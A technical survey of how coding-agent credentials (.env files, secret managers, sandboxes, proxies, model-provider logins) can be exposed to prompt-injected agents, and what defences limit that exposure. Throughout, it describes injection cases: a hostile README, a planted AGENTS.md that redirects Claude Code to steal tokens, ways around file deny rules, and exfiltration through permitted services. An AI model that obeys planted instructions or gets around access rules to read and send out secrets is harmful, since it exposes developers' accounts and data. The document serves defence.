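The usual solution is to store passwords in a secret manager, but managers can deliver a password in different ways, and some of these do little to protect it from an agent that has been prompt-injected. For example, suppose an online shop's code connects to a database with a password. The developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent reads a README containing a hostile instruction to find passwords.

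The simplest place for the password is a .env file, a plain list of names and values in the project folder. When the shop's program starts, it loads the list into its environment variables, and the code reads the password from there. According to the eve.gd blog post *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), the method is common because it is simple, it works, and experienced developers make sure that git ignores the file. Ideally the file would contain only test credentials, but the post calls that expectation naive because many smaller services have no test mode, so the developer uses the real key.

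A git ignore entry keeps a file out of commits but doesn't hide it from programs on the same computer. The injected agent can open the .env file at any time, even if the shop isn't running. The password then ends up in the model's context and in the session transcript on disk. This may happen even if the agent never deliberately opens the file. Goldberg's *From .env to Leakage*, published by the security vendor Knostic, reports that Claude Code loaded .env secrets automatically.

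### Telling the agent not to open the file

Many developers keep the .env file and forbid the agent to read it. The easiest way is to add a sentence to the project's standing instructions. A model may follow that sentence reliably in ordinary work, but during a prompt injection it may obey the injected instruction instead.

A deny rule in Claude Code's settings is stronger because the program around the model enforces it. In *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, McCanna gives deny rules for .env files and the SSH and cloud folders, and advises developers to test them by asking Claude to read a blocked file. He still expects that relying on these rules will eventually go wrong.

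jankovd, in *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, explains one reason. A rule that blocks the file-reading tool doesn't cover shell commands, and so many ordinary commands can print a file that nobody could list them all. An agent could also write a short program that reads it.

Microsoft found a gap in the version of Claude Code that runs on GitHub Actions. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the file-reading tool could still open the system file in which Linux lists a program's environment variables. This exposed the Anthropic API key and potentially other credentials. Anthropic closed the gap in version 2.1.128.

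In both cases the rule worked for the tool it covered, but the agent had another tool that it didn't cover. These demonstrations show that a way around the rule exists, but they don't measure how often an agent would take it. They are enough to show that such rules can't be relied on against an attacker, who can keep trying different wordings.

Auto mode doesn't help here either. Anthropic puts file reads on a fixed list of safe actions that skip the classifier, so the agent can open the .env file unless a deny rule blocks it. The classifier may still stop the agent from sending the contents somewhere, but by then the agent has already read them.

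The operating system can enforce the ban more thoroughly. If the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and denies access to the .env file, the ban covers every shell command and every program it starts. That includes the shop's own tests, so if the agent runs them inside the sandbox, they can't load the password, and any test that needs the database fails. The developer then has to choose between hiding the password and letting the agent run those tests.

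### A manager that fills a program's environment

In the second set-up, the password is in a secret manager and the project folder contains only its name:

1. The developer logs in to the manager.
2. The developer starts a program through the manager's command-line tool.
3. The tool fetches the password and places it in the program's environment variables, without writing a file.
4. When the program ends, that copy disappears.

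If the program is the agent itself, every command it runs inherits the password. An injected agent can't find a .env file, but it can print its own environment and get the same value. Spence's *nopeek* describes a small tool of this kind for Claude Code, which loads keys into the session and shows the agent their names but not their values. This makes accidents less likely, because the password doesn't normally reach the transcript or a saved rule, but an injected agent could still read the value from the shell. nopeek stores keys that should always be available in a file that only its owner can read, but the agent runs as that owner, so it can read the file too.

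The developer could instead start only the shop through the manager, in a separate terminal, and start the agent without the password. This is better because it keeps the password out of the agent's own environment, but the agent can still get it in three ways. On Linux, programs can normally read the environment of other programs under the same user account. The agent can also edit the shop's code so that it writes the password to a log the next time it runs. And if the manager's login is still open, the agent can run the same command as the developer. Hostile code can also use an open login, and the malicious version of Nx Console in 2026 looked for one.

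To close these routes, the developer has to run the shop under another account or on another machine, and review the agent's changes before running them with the real password. Reed recommends that developers run any command that involves a credential themselves, in their own terminal. That keeps the password away from the agent, but the developer has to run each database test by hand and report the result to the agent.

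### A manager that the agent can query

In the third set-up, the agent can query the manager itself, through a command-line tool or an MCP server. When the agent needs the database, it requests the password by name. The manager checks that the login is valid and permits access to this secret, then returns the value as text.

The vault's encryption protects the password from somebody who steals the vault's files, but not from a request that passes the manager's checks. The injected agent's request passes because it comes from the right program with a valid login, and the manager can't determine whether it serves the developer's task or the hostile README. The same failure occurred in GitLost, when GitHub correctly served a private file to an agent that had permission to read it.

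This set-up can increase the agent's reach. The shop's .env file might contain six values, but if the agent uses the developer's login to a manager that stores 200 secrets for all the company's projects, the injected agent can request any of them. The agent therefore needs a machine identity that can read only the secrets for this job.

The returned password can also leak by accident. Once it is in the conversation, the agent may type it into a command. If the developer then tells Claude Code not to ask again before running that command, Claude Code saves the command, including the password, in the settings file.

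| Set-up | Could the password end up in a saved rule? | Could an injected agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| .env file | Yes, if the agent reads the file and types the value | Yes, by opening the file |
| Manager fills the agent's environment | Unlikely if commands use the variable's name | Yes, by printing the environment |
| Manager fills only the shop's environment, same user account | Unlikely, because the agent doesn't normally see the value | Yes, with more effort |
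| Manager the agent can query | Yes, if the agent types the returned value | Yes, by asking |

Keeping passwords out of commands would have prevented most of the leaks that Apiiro found, and the two set-ups in the middle of the table make this easy. Prompt injection can do the same harm in the first, second and fourth rows, and that harm is at best somewhat less likely in the third. Keeping the password from the agent completely requires something outside its environment to use it on the agent's behalf, as a credential-injecting proxy does.

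### What a manager is still good for

A secret manager makes it easier to replace a password. With .env files, the shop's password may be on eight developers' laptops, and changing it means updating eight files. With a manager, an administrator changes it once, and each program gets the new value the next time it starts. Most leaked secrets stay valid because replacing them is a nuisance, so easier replacement could matter as much as where the password is stored.

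A manager can also log who requested which secret, which helps in working out what an injected agent took. Some managers also create a temporary database account for each request, which expires after, say, an hour. Like short-lived tokens, these accounts help only if the thief doesn't use them before they expire.

Moving a password into a manager doesn't remove the copies that already exist. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines hit by the second Shai-Hulud worm and found 33,185 distinct secrets in 294,842 places, about nine per secret. A developer who moves the shop's password should also change it, so that the old copies stop working.

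With any of these set-ups, the shop's developer can also give the agent a separate database of invented customers, with its own password. The injected agent can still read that password, but it opens nothing of value. This is harder to do for outside services that have no test mode, and somebody will still be tempted to paste in the real password when a fault appears only with real data.

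## Docker Sandboxes and similar systems: containers that hold no credentials

An agent that can ask a secret manager for a password can still leak it. To prevent this, a developer can run the agent in a container that holds no credentials and let a program outside the container use them on the agent's behalf. Docker Sandboxes works this way. The protection depends on what else gets into the container and on which requests the outside program accepts.

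### What gets into a development container

A container is a set of programs that the operating system gives its own file system, list of running programs and network connection. The editor normally mounts the project folder in a development container (makes it available inside) and nothing else from the laptop, unless somebody adds it. If a developer installs a poisoned package inside the container, the package's script can search the home folder but won't find SSH keys or cloud credentials there.

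Development tools restore some of the access because developers expect Git to work inside the container. According to VS Code's *Sharing Git credentials with your container*, the editor's extension for development containers copies the developer's Git settings and reuses logins kept in a credential helper, a program that stores Git passwords. DevPod also shares Git and Docker logins automatically, according to its *Reuse local credentials*, but the developer can turn this off. A credential helper returns the real password or token, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection inside the container can obtain it too.

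Both tools also forward the SSH agent, a background program unrelated to AI that holds the developer's private keys and signs login requests with them. Programs in the container can't copy the keys, but they can ask for a signature and log in wherever the keys work. The Cursor editor also forwards the SSH agent but doesn't pass in custom Git credentials, according to a staff reply in the forum thread *Git credentials are not remembered inside dev container*.

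Some developers mount their whole home folder so that tools find their settings, which gives the agent access to almost everything the container had kept out. Mounting the Docker socket, through which programs control Docker on the laptop, is as bad because it would give the agent full access to the developer's environment, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. The container's configuration may also pass in environment variables, such as API keys that the project's tests need.

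A container can also get credentials that nobody put there. On a machine rented from a cloud provider, programs can request temporary credentials for the machine's account from the metadata service, an internal web address. A container on that machine may be able to reach the same address.

| What can enter | Ordinary development container | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder, including any .env file | Yes | Yes, if the developer shares the folder |
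| Home folder | Only if somebody mounts it | Only if the developer shares it |
| Git login | VS Code and DevPod pass it in automatically | The real token stays on the laptop, and a proxy adds it to requests |
| SSH agent | VS Code, DevPod and Cursor forward it | Forwarded by default |
| Environment variables | Those the configuration passes in | No real credentials unless the developer sets them |
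| Cloud metadata service | Sometimes reachable on a cloud machine | Blocked by default |

The last entry is based on two versions of Docker's *Default security posture*. The May 2026 version says Docker blocks link-local addresses, which include the metadata service's address. The July version says Docker blocks every outgoing TCP connection, the kind web requests use, unless a rule allows it.

### The boundary around a Docker sandbox

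Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let hostile code escape the container. Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent has administrator rights there and a separate copy of Docker for building and running containers, so it doesn't need the laptop's Docker socket.

The command that starts a sandbox shares the current folder by default, so a developer who runs it from the home folder would share the SSH keys and cloud credentials stored there. In clone mode the agent works on its own copy of the repository and can't change the original, but Docker warns that the agent can still read the whole original folder, including files that Git ignores. The online shop's .env file would be as exposed as before. Docker advises keeping secrets outside the folder.

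Without clone mode, the agent edits the developer's files directly. These can include files that run automatically on the laptop, such as Git hooks (scripts that Git runs on events like commits) and the editor's startup tasks. A prompt-injected agent could plant a hook that runs with the developer's full access at the next commit. Changes to hooks don't appear in `git diff`, so the developer has to check for them separately. Docker recommends treating files from a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

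Two other connections cross the sandbox boundary. Docker says that local MCP servers run on the laptop, not in the sandbox, so the agent can use whatever access their tools have. Sandboxes can also share a folder of reusable instructions for agents. If one sandbox can write to that folder, a prompt-injected agent there can change what agents in other sandboxes read.

### One GitHub request, step by step

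The sandbox has no GitHub token, so a credential-injecting proxy on the laptop supplies it. Suppose the agent has fixed a bug and wants to open a pull request. The developer has already stored a token in the laptop's keychain or given Docker a command that prints one. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the request then goes through the following steps:

1. Inside the sandbox, GitHub's command-line tool has a placeholder such as "proxy-managed" instead of a token. It puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header, the part that proves who is asking.
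2. The request goes to the proxy on the laptop. The proxy checks whether the sandbox's network rules allow the destination, api.github.com, and refuses the request if they don't.
3. The proxy compares the destination with the addresses it has for GitHub. There are six, including api.github.com and gist.github.com, where users publish snippets of text.
4. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do this because the sandbox trusts certificates that Docker's proxy issues, as Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* explains, so the command-line tool accepts the proxy in GitHub's place.
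5. The proxy fetches the real token and overwrites the authorization header with it. If the token comes from a command, the proxy keeps it for 55 minutes by default before running the command again.
6. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which treats it as an ordinary request from the developer. The reply goes back to the agent.

If the agent prints its environment, or the conversation is saved in a transcript or settings file, the output or file contains the placeholder instead of the real credential. The proxy adds credentials only to encrypted requests and forwards unencrypted ones without them.

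Overwriting the header also closes one exfiltration channel. An attacker could include their own API key in a hostile instruction so that the agent uploads stolen files to the attacker's account at a service the network rules allow. If the developer has stored a credential for that service, the proxy replaces the attacker's key with it, and the files should go to the developer's account instead. A proxy that replaces only its own placeholder might let the request through with the attacker's key unchanged.

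Docker uses placeholder replacement for what it calls custom secrets, an experimental feature for services outside its built-in list. In August 2026, Docker said that the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to the chosen service. An agent compromised by prompt injection could therefore have published the real key by writing the placeholder into a public comment on that service. The current version replaces the placeholder only in particular headers.

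A service can also send a secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy looks for custom secrets in responses, including some encoded forms, and masks them. Docker says this can't guarantee the secret stays hidden, because a service might split it across several fields. The proxy doesn't filter responses from built-in services such as GitHub, so safety there depends on the service not repeating the token.

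Some settings weaken this protection. Stored secrets are available to every sandbox unless the developer limits them to one. Whoever writes a kit, Docker's term for an add-on package, can choose to send the real login token into the sandbox.

### Anthropic's guidance and the open tools

Anthropic recommends the same pattern for Claude Code and notes that the proxy can also log every request and restrict which services the agent reaches. In its strictest container example, the container has no network, only a connection to the proxy.

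Anthropic also acknowledges that decrypting traffic to arbitrary services requires installing and managing the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment. Some programs, including one of the usual ways of making web requests in Node.js, ignore the standard proxy settings and connect directly, so the operator has to redirect their traffic at the network level. Decryption is unnecessary if the agent instead calls a custom tool, such as an MCP server for Git, and a service outside the container makes the authenticated request.

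Hosted services have adopted the pattern too. In *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), Cloudflare announced code that runs outside the sandbox, holds the secrets and attaches them to outgoing requests.

Two open tools, Varlock and fnox, run a similar proxy on an ordinary laptop. The developer writes rules for which secret may go to which service, then starts the agent through the tool. The agent gets placeholders, and a local proxy swaps them for real values in requests that match a rule. Varlock's *Credential proxy* and fnox's *Credential proxy* openly describe what this doesn't cover, which is unusual.

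| | Docker Sandboxes | Varlock | fnox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the agent from the developer's account | Yes, with a virtual machine | Only with its sandbox option or a separate container | No, unless the developer adds a container |
| Services without a rule | Blocked | Open by default | Blocked by default |
| What a credential rule can match | Service address and header | Address, path and method | Address, path, method and header |
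| Secrets that a service sends back | Masked for custom secrets, with gaps | Masked only in small, uncompressed text responses | Replaced with the placeholder |

The first row matters most because, without a container, the agent runs under the developer's own account, and both projects say it can get around the proxy. It could read the stored configuration or run fnox's command for retrieving a secret. On its own, the proxy prevents a password from leaking by accident into a transcript, but it doesn't stop a prompt-injected agent from looking for the password elsewhere. fnox advises running untrusted agents in a container or virtual machine that can reach the network only through the proxy.

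Varlock points out another weakness in its masking of responses. The proxy doesn't scan compressed replies, and the program making the request can ask for one. If a service repeats credentials in its replies, an agent that can reach it can probably recover the secret. Varlock tells users to connect secrets only to services they trust not to repeat them.

### Does the key stay hidden?

The most direct tests come from Corvic AI, whose vault works like these proxies. On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments in the company's own sandbox. In each, they gave the sandbox one connector (a stored link to an outside service) and searched for the credential from inside.

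In the GitHub experiment, a program sent a request without a credential and GitHub returned an authenticated user's details, so the vault had added the token on the way. The researchers didn't find the token anywhere they looked. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a secret, and 12 common locations for credential files were empty. Three websites that echo requests back received no token, and an unrelated service, OpenAI's API, rejected the request for lack of a login. Requests to Google's and Amazon's metadata services timed out.

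All 16 probes gave the result the researchers had specified in advance. One connector failed, but they scored that separately from security. FRED, an economic data service, expects the key in the web address, but the vault was configured to send it in a header. FRED rejected the request and no secret leaked. To a developer, this looks like an unexplained error, since the key is correct.

The experiments were a vendor's check of its own product, and Kenney and colleagues say that the 16 chosen probes can't be used to estimate how often such a system fails. They didn't test redirects, a compromised service, the renewal of login tokens or prompt injections. The probes usefully show that the credential wasn't in the parts of this sandbox that they searched, but they don't measure what a hostile instruction could make an agent do with the connector.

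### CapSeal: permission for one kind of request

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, argue that an ordinary proxy leaves the agent too much freedom, because it can send any request to a permitted service. In their design, the agent never composes an authenticated request. It asks a broker, a trusted program on the same machine, for permission to perform one kind of action:

1. The agent opens a session, and the broker records which program is on the other end.
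2. The agent requests a capability, naming the secret and the limits it needs. For a web request these are the method, address, path and the permitted form of the contents.
3. The broker checks the request against its policy and allows it, refuses it or asks for further approval.
4. If the broker allows it, the agent receives a handle, which works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls.
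5. The agent submits the details of an action with the handle. The broker checks them against the limits, adds the secret, performs the action and records it in a log designed to reveal tampering.

CapSeal restricts SSH more than Docker does. Docker lets programs in the sandbox ask the developer's SSH agent for signatures, and once they log in to a server, its permissions determine what they can do. CapSeal's broker logs in itself and runs only commands that fit an approved template, on a server whose identity it has checked. Jin and colleagues accept that this breaks existing workflows that rely on SSH forwarding.

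The CapSeal paper reports completed tests, although its abstract describes an "evaluation plan". In trials using scripted prompts designed to extract an API key for web requests, the key leaked every time with two comparison systems that gave it to the agent directly, and never with CapSeal. All three systems completed every legitimate task. A typical web request took about 0.15 milliseconds longer through CapSeal than when sent directly, which is negligible next to a model's response time.

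The tests on misuse are much less informative. The researchers tried to make each system use a credential on the wrong server or for a forbidden command. No attempt succeeded, even against the two systems with no protection, so the results don't show whether CapSeal's limits helped. The reported confidence interval of 0 to 3.7% corresponds to about 100 trials in each case. The targets were on the researchers' own machine and scripts ran the trials, so the 100% leak rate for the comparison systems is also weak evidence of how often a real agent would reveal a key.

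### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents working for a healthcare technology company. They ran on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. On 11 March 2026, an audit by another AI agent found 12 API keys in one agent's shell startup file, including a GitHub token. On two machines, any account could read the configuration file that held an agent's credentials. The company fixed the four most serious findings the same day.

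Maiti's remedy is a credential proxy in a sidecar, a separate container that runs next to the agent's. The agent sends its requests to the sidecar, which adds the key and passes them on. The sidecar can also limit how many requests the agent makes, how large they are and where they go.

The paper's details don't support its abstract's claim of a deployed system with results from 90 days of use. Maiti's table of the company's set-ups lists the proxy only under the architecture the company was moving to. The latest version in use still kept credentials in .env files, with tighter file permissions. The dated events span 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March, and the paper appeared in March. Maiti also lists which of his controls should stop each of eleven attacks from an earlier study, but this is an analysis and not a test. The audit is good evidence that agents' credentials end up scattered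 across their machines, but not of how the proxy performs.

### Using the access without the key

An agent that can't see a key can still use the access it gives. An injected agent can send a request through the proxy, and the proxy will add the credential as it does for legitimate work. In GitLost, a gateway outside the container held the token, but the private file still became public. Similarly, in the ratings by Kenney and colleagues, the vault cut the score for an attacker replaying a long-lived token from 20 to 8, but cut the score for a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

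Docker's GitHub set-up shows how this could happen. Its documentation suggests taking the token from the GitHub command-line tool, and that token is normally the developer's own. A prompt-injected agent could use it to read a private repository and publish the contents elsewhere on GitHub, and the proxy would authenticate both requests. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com opens a possible exfiltration channel.

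If a developer had installed the poisoned Nx package inside such a sandbox in August 2025, the script's command for printing the GitHub token would have returned the placeholder. The script would then have sent GitHub a request to create a public repository, and the proxy would have added the real token to it. The upload could have worked unless the script had first checked that the token looked genuine, but it would have contained only files from the sandbox and the placeholder, not the real token. The attacker could therefore have acted only through the script while it was running, and could not have used the token two days later to expose the developer's private repositories.

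The simplest way to limit misuse is to give the proxy a token with fewer permissions. The developer can store a fine-grained GitHub token for one repository and make it available to one sandbox, instead of using the general login.

### Limiting what the proxy will pass on

A proxy can restrict requests more finely than some tokens can. The example in fnox's documentation lets the agent use its GitHub token only to read, create and update things in one organisation's repositories. The agent couldn't publish a gist or create a repository in the developer's personal account, because those requests go to different paths. It could still copy text from one of the organisation's private repositories into a comment on a public one, as in GitLost, unless the developer narrowed the rule to a single repository.

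Rules based on method and path don't suit every service. GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main programming interfaces, uses the same method and path for reading and writing, and GitHub's command-line tool relies on it for much of its work. Blocking that path would stop the tool from working normally, so a proxy would have to allow it and inspect the contents of each request to tell operations apart. CapSeal checks contents against a permitted form, but a comment made of stolen source code has the same form as any other comment.

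A person can decide on requests that no rule can sort reliably. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring approval for deletion, publication outside the company, bulk export, and changes to permissions or live systems. Approval at the proxy has an advantage over approval in the agent's own window, because the proxy can show the actual request and the agent can't change how it appears. The list of actions that need approval has to stay short, or developers will stop reading the requests.

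The third limit is on which destinations the agent can reach. Docker Sandboxes starts with a list of allowed destinations, but Docker notes that the list includes broad entries such as \*.googleapis.com, which covers many services besides AI. Docker's *Policies* also explains how to allow all outgoing traffic with a single wildcard rule, which a developer may be tempted to add when a package fails to download. Vercel gives its hosted sandboxes unrestricted internet access by default.

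Restrictions on outgoing traffic have also failed because of bugs. *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, an entry in GitLab's database of security flaws, describes a bug that Anthropic has since fixed. The software didn't properly enforce the restriction for users who had listed no allowed domains, although an empty list looks like the strictest setting. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12039*, a partly machine-written summary of another flaw, reports that version 0.13.0 of Docker Sandboxes let programs look up any internet name, and that hostile code could send data out by hiding it in the lookups. Docker now says that its network rules cover these lookups.

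Some jobs don't need the proxy to hold a GitHub token. In clone mode, the developer can fetch the agent's changes from the sandbox, review them and push them from the laptop. A prompt-injected agent then has no GitHub account to misuse, as long as the developer also turns off SSH forwarding. The agent can still read the project and contact allowed services, including its model provider, which requires a separate login.

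## Stolen agent logins: the one credential an agent always needs

A developer can keep GitHub tokens, database passwords and cloud keys away from an agent, but the agent still has to contact its model. Unless the model runs on the developer's computer, every request must include proof of which account to charge, normally a bearer credential.

The credential is usually either an API key or an OAuth login. An API key is a string that a developer creates on the provider's website, and it usually works until somebody revokes it. A developer who signs in through a browser gets an OAuth login instead. Like GitHub's expiring logins, it consists of a refresh token and a short-lived access token that the agent sends with each request. According to SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), the login files that Codex and Claude Code keep on disk may contain both.

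### A planted file that redirects Claude Code

In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents on its customers' computers, reported stopping a customer's agent from installing a malicious npm package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. Nobody knew how the file got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without a click or permission. When the researchers tested the file, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the package.

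The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then wrote their own instruction file for Claude Code. The file described a settings change as pointing to the company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's requests to a server they controlled. Each request carried the user's login token. When the researchers replayed a captured token to Anthropic's real service, it accepted them as the victim.

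Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses one that looks wrong, but the attack worked about half the time. Help Net Security applies that figure to the settings change, while Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* applies it to the whole attack, including the commands the fake server sent back. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts, so the figure is only a rough guide. The file on the customer's computer targeted Codex, and the token theft was the researchers' own variation.

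The conditions for the attack are fairly common among Forever's customers. About half run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. The researchers also advise reading any instruction file in a newly copied repository before starting an agent.

Companies can change the address Claude Code sends requests to, so that requests go through their own gateway or to a regional address, but Claude Code sends the user's sign-in token to whatever address is set (Backslash Security, 2026). Anthropic fixed a related flaw in January 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* (2026), a hostile repository could supply its own address, and Claude Code would contact it before asking whether the user trusted the project. The fix didn't stop Forever's attack,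 in which the agent changes the setting itself.

### What a thief can do with the login

In November 2026 the security company Darktrace published a laboratory test of what an attacker can do with a stolen Claude credential. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* reports that the researchers started from a developer's machine they had already compromised, on a simulated company network. They used memory stores, a feature of Anthropic's platform in which agents keep text notes between sessions, to send jobs to Claude Code on that machine and read the results. In nine jobs, the agent mapped the network, found a working employee login and copied a 1 GB file to Anthropic's servers. All of this traffic went to the address that Claude Code normally contacts, so a network rule allowing traffic only to the model provider wouldn't have stopped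 it.

A standard API key could reach the memory stores, but an OAuth login couldn't. Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform and hasn't seen attackers use the technique. Its chief AI officer, Tim Bazalgette, says OpenAI has an equivalent of the file-upload service.

A stolen key can also expose files that a team has stored with the provider. The security company Check Point found that one key could be enough to read, change or delete files in a shared workspace, according to IT-Online's *Critical Claude code flaws exposed* (2026).

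The most direct way to make money from a stolen login is to sell the model usage. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes unofficial resellers, known as transfer stations, that forward customers' requests to the official services, often with stolen credentials. In some cases attackers connected an exposed credential to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. Okta, which sells login systems, mentions a $25,000 bill for a software architect. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes sellers who abuse free sign-up bonuses and startup credits instead of using stolen logins.

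The agent's past sessions may be worth more to a thief than its model usage. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises a theft that Cursor disclosed in November 2026. The attacker used an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models, to copy stored records of agent sessions. Some of the records contained credentials that gave access to Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. This theft didn't involve a developer's agent login, but it shows how much access an attacker can get from a few old sessions. The credentials in those sessions affected under 0.01% of Cursor's customers.

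Malware that steals the login may find other credentials beside it. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Mitiga found tokens for connected tools stored in plain text in Claude Code's settings file. The antivirus company Gen Digital cautions that a stolen configuration doesn't give access to every connected service, because some use short-lived credentials or protected storage.

### Evidence that criminals look for these logins

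On 15 October 2026 the security company Symantec reported on Aoki, an infostealer (malware that collects saved passwords and logins). *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that early versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The newest version also takes files and tokens belonging to Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and GitHub Copilot. Symantec concludes that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment card data.

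That conclusion goes further than the evidence. *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている*, by 一色, the editor of the Japanese site Deep Insider, points out that Symantec doesn't give a number of victims or say how anyone used the stolen AI credentials. A week later, Check Point described an infostealer called Aokigahara with a module for AI sessions. It is probably the same program, since Symantec took the name Aoki from the word "Aokigahara" in the code. Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions* says Check Point couldn't confirm that anybody had resold or reused the logins.

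Other reports make resale seem more likely. In August 2026, Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* described a different infostealer, sold by subscription, that targets eight AI development tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google has seen a group it calls UNC6780 collect credentials for AI tools and sell them to other criminals.

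Okta examined a free sample of stolen data from 5,871 infected computers, released on 2 August 2026. It found 24 API keys for AI services that still worked, and 561 Anthropic login tokens from 404 of the machines (about 7%), of which 164 had not expired. The login tokens came from web browsers, so they don't show how many coding agents' logins were stolen. Okta also says most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting the 4,144 machines with Google logins, which open all of Google's services, not just its AI services.

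### How well each practice protects this login

The table shows how each practice applies to theft by a planted file that redirects requests and theft by malware that copies the login from the laptop.

| Practice | Planted file redirects requests | Malware copies the login | Available by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Reduced, once the user corrects the address | Little change if the thief also gets the refresh token | Yes, for OAuth access tokens |
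| Narrower key type | Unchanged, because the token was already an OAuth login | Reduced, because an OAuth login can't reach memory stores | At Anthropic, by using OAuth in place of a standard API key |
| Spending limit | Reduced, for the bill only | Reduced, for the bill only | At OpenAI and Anthropic, for API keys |
| Login held by a proxy outside the container | Prevented | Prevented inside the container, unchanged on the laptop itself | From Docker and in open tools; Anthropic recommends the pattern |
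| Fixed address for the model service | Prevented | Unchanged | Not by default in Claude Code, but a network rule can do the same job |

Short lifetimes do more against resale than they did in the earlier incidents, because the bill grows for as long as the thief can use the login. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports that in 27 infections investigated by the security company Elastic, attackers used stolen credentials of various kinds an average of eight minutes after infection. An access token that lasts an hour has 30 minutes left on average when it is stolen, so an eight-minute delay leaves the thief about 22 minutes of use. If a transfer station spends $240,000 a day through a login, those 22 minutes cost about $3,700, compared with $960,000 for a key that works for four days.

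This gain disappears if the thief can keep getting new tokens. A redirected request normally carries only the access token, but as long as the false address stays in the settings, each new request sends the thief a fresh one. Malware that copies the login file may also get the refresh token. Forever Security therefore tells anyone who finds a planted file to assume the login has leaked and replace it.

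### Narrower keys and spending limits

Using an OAuth login instead of a standard API key would have closed the command route in Darktrace's test, and Bazalgette recommends it wherever the platform allows. It wouldn't stop resale, because buyers want to send prompts and a stolen OAuth login still lets them. Even a key that allowed only prompts would keep its resale value. Keys with narrower permissions mainly protect stored files and account settings.

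Account settings control the other protections. Unit 42 warns that a privileged developer account can create new keys, remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts. An agent needs none of these permissions, so the developer should give it a credential without them.

According to Okta, OpenAI and Anthropic both let users cap a key's usage. If the software architect with the $25,000 bill had set a $500 monthly limit, and the provider had enforced it promptly, the theft could have cost him at most 2% of that bill. But once the thief reaches the limit, the developer can't work either. A subscription without extra usage turned on also stops when its allowance runs out, as 一色 notes, whereas automatic top-ups on a prepaid account can continue until the owner notices. Turning them off is an easy improvement, although a spending limit doesn't protect files or sessions.

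Okta adds that some API keys can be restricted to known network addresses. A reseller who copied such a key couldn't use it from another network, so the restriction protects against resale better than a spending limit does. It suits a company whose requests leave through one gateway better than a developer who works from home and cafés. Malware on the developer's machine could still send requests from the permitted address.

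### Moving the login or fixing the address

If a credential-injecting proxy holds the login outside the container, as described for Docker Sandboxes, a redirected request carries only a placeholder, so the login would be safe. Docker's default network rules would also block the request. Varlock's looser rules would let it through, and the attacker's false server could then pose as the model and give the agent commands.

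The proxy would also make Darktrace's technique harder. An injected agent could write to the memory stores through the proxy, but the attacker would need a credential for the same account to read the results.

The login still has to be somewhere, and on a laptop the proxy only moves it out of the container. Aoki runs on the laptop itself and also targets password managers. Forever Security's study of built-in browsers, covered in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), found another way for a hostile project to read files on the laptop. A company can keep the provider's login off laptops by running a shared gateway, but the gateway then holds keys for many people. In October 2026 the makers of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, announced that an intruder might have taken API keys that customers stored in its hosted Console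 service. 一色 reports that this affected 1.4% of Console users and that some people complained of charges they didn't recognise, although these may have had other causes. KPMG's *AI's Emerging Threat* describes an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used open-source proxy for AI services.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. That is reasonable for the instruction file, but Claude Code could still protect an Anthropic login by refusing to send it to any address that isn't Anthropic's, whatever the settings said. The planted file would then have redirected the requests without the token. Companies with their own gateway would need an exception, which an administrator could store where the agent can't change it.

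Until the vendors do this, a developer can get most of the benefit by running the agent in a container that can connect only to the model provider or the company's gateway. The agent must not be able to change this rule, since an attacker who can trick it into changing its settings could trick it into changing the rule too. Without such a container, the remaining defence is to check the agent's settings for an address the developer didn't set, as Forever Security advises in TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. By the time a developer finds one, the token has probably already been stolen.

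## How many reported incidents each practice would have prevented

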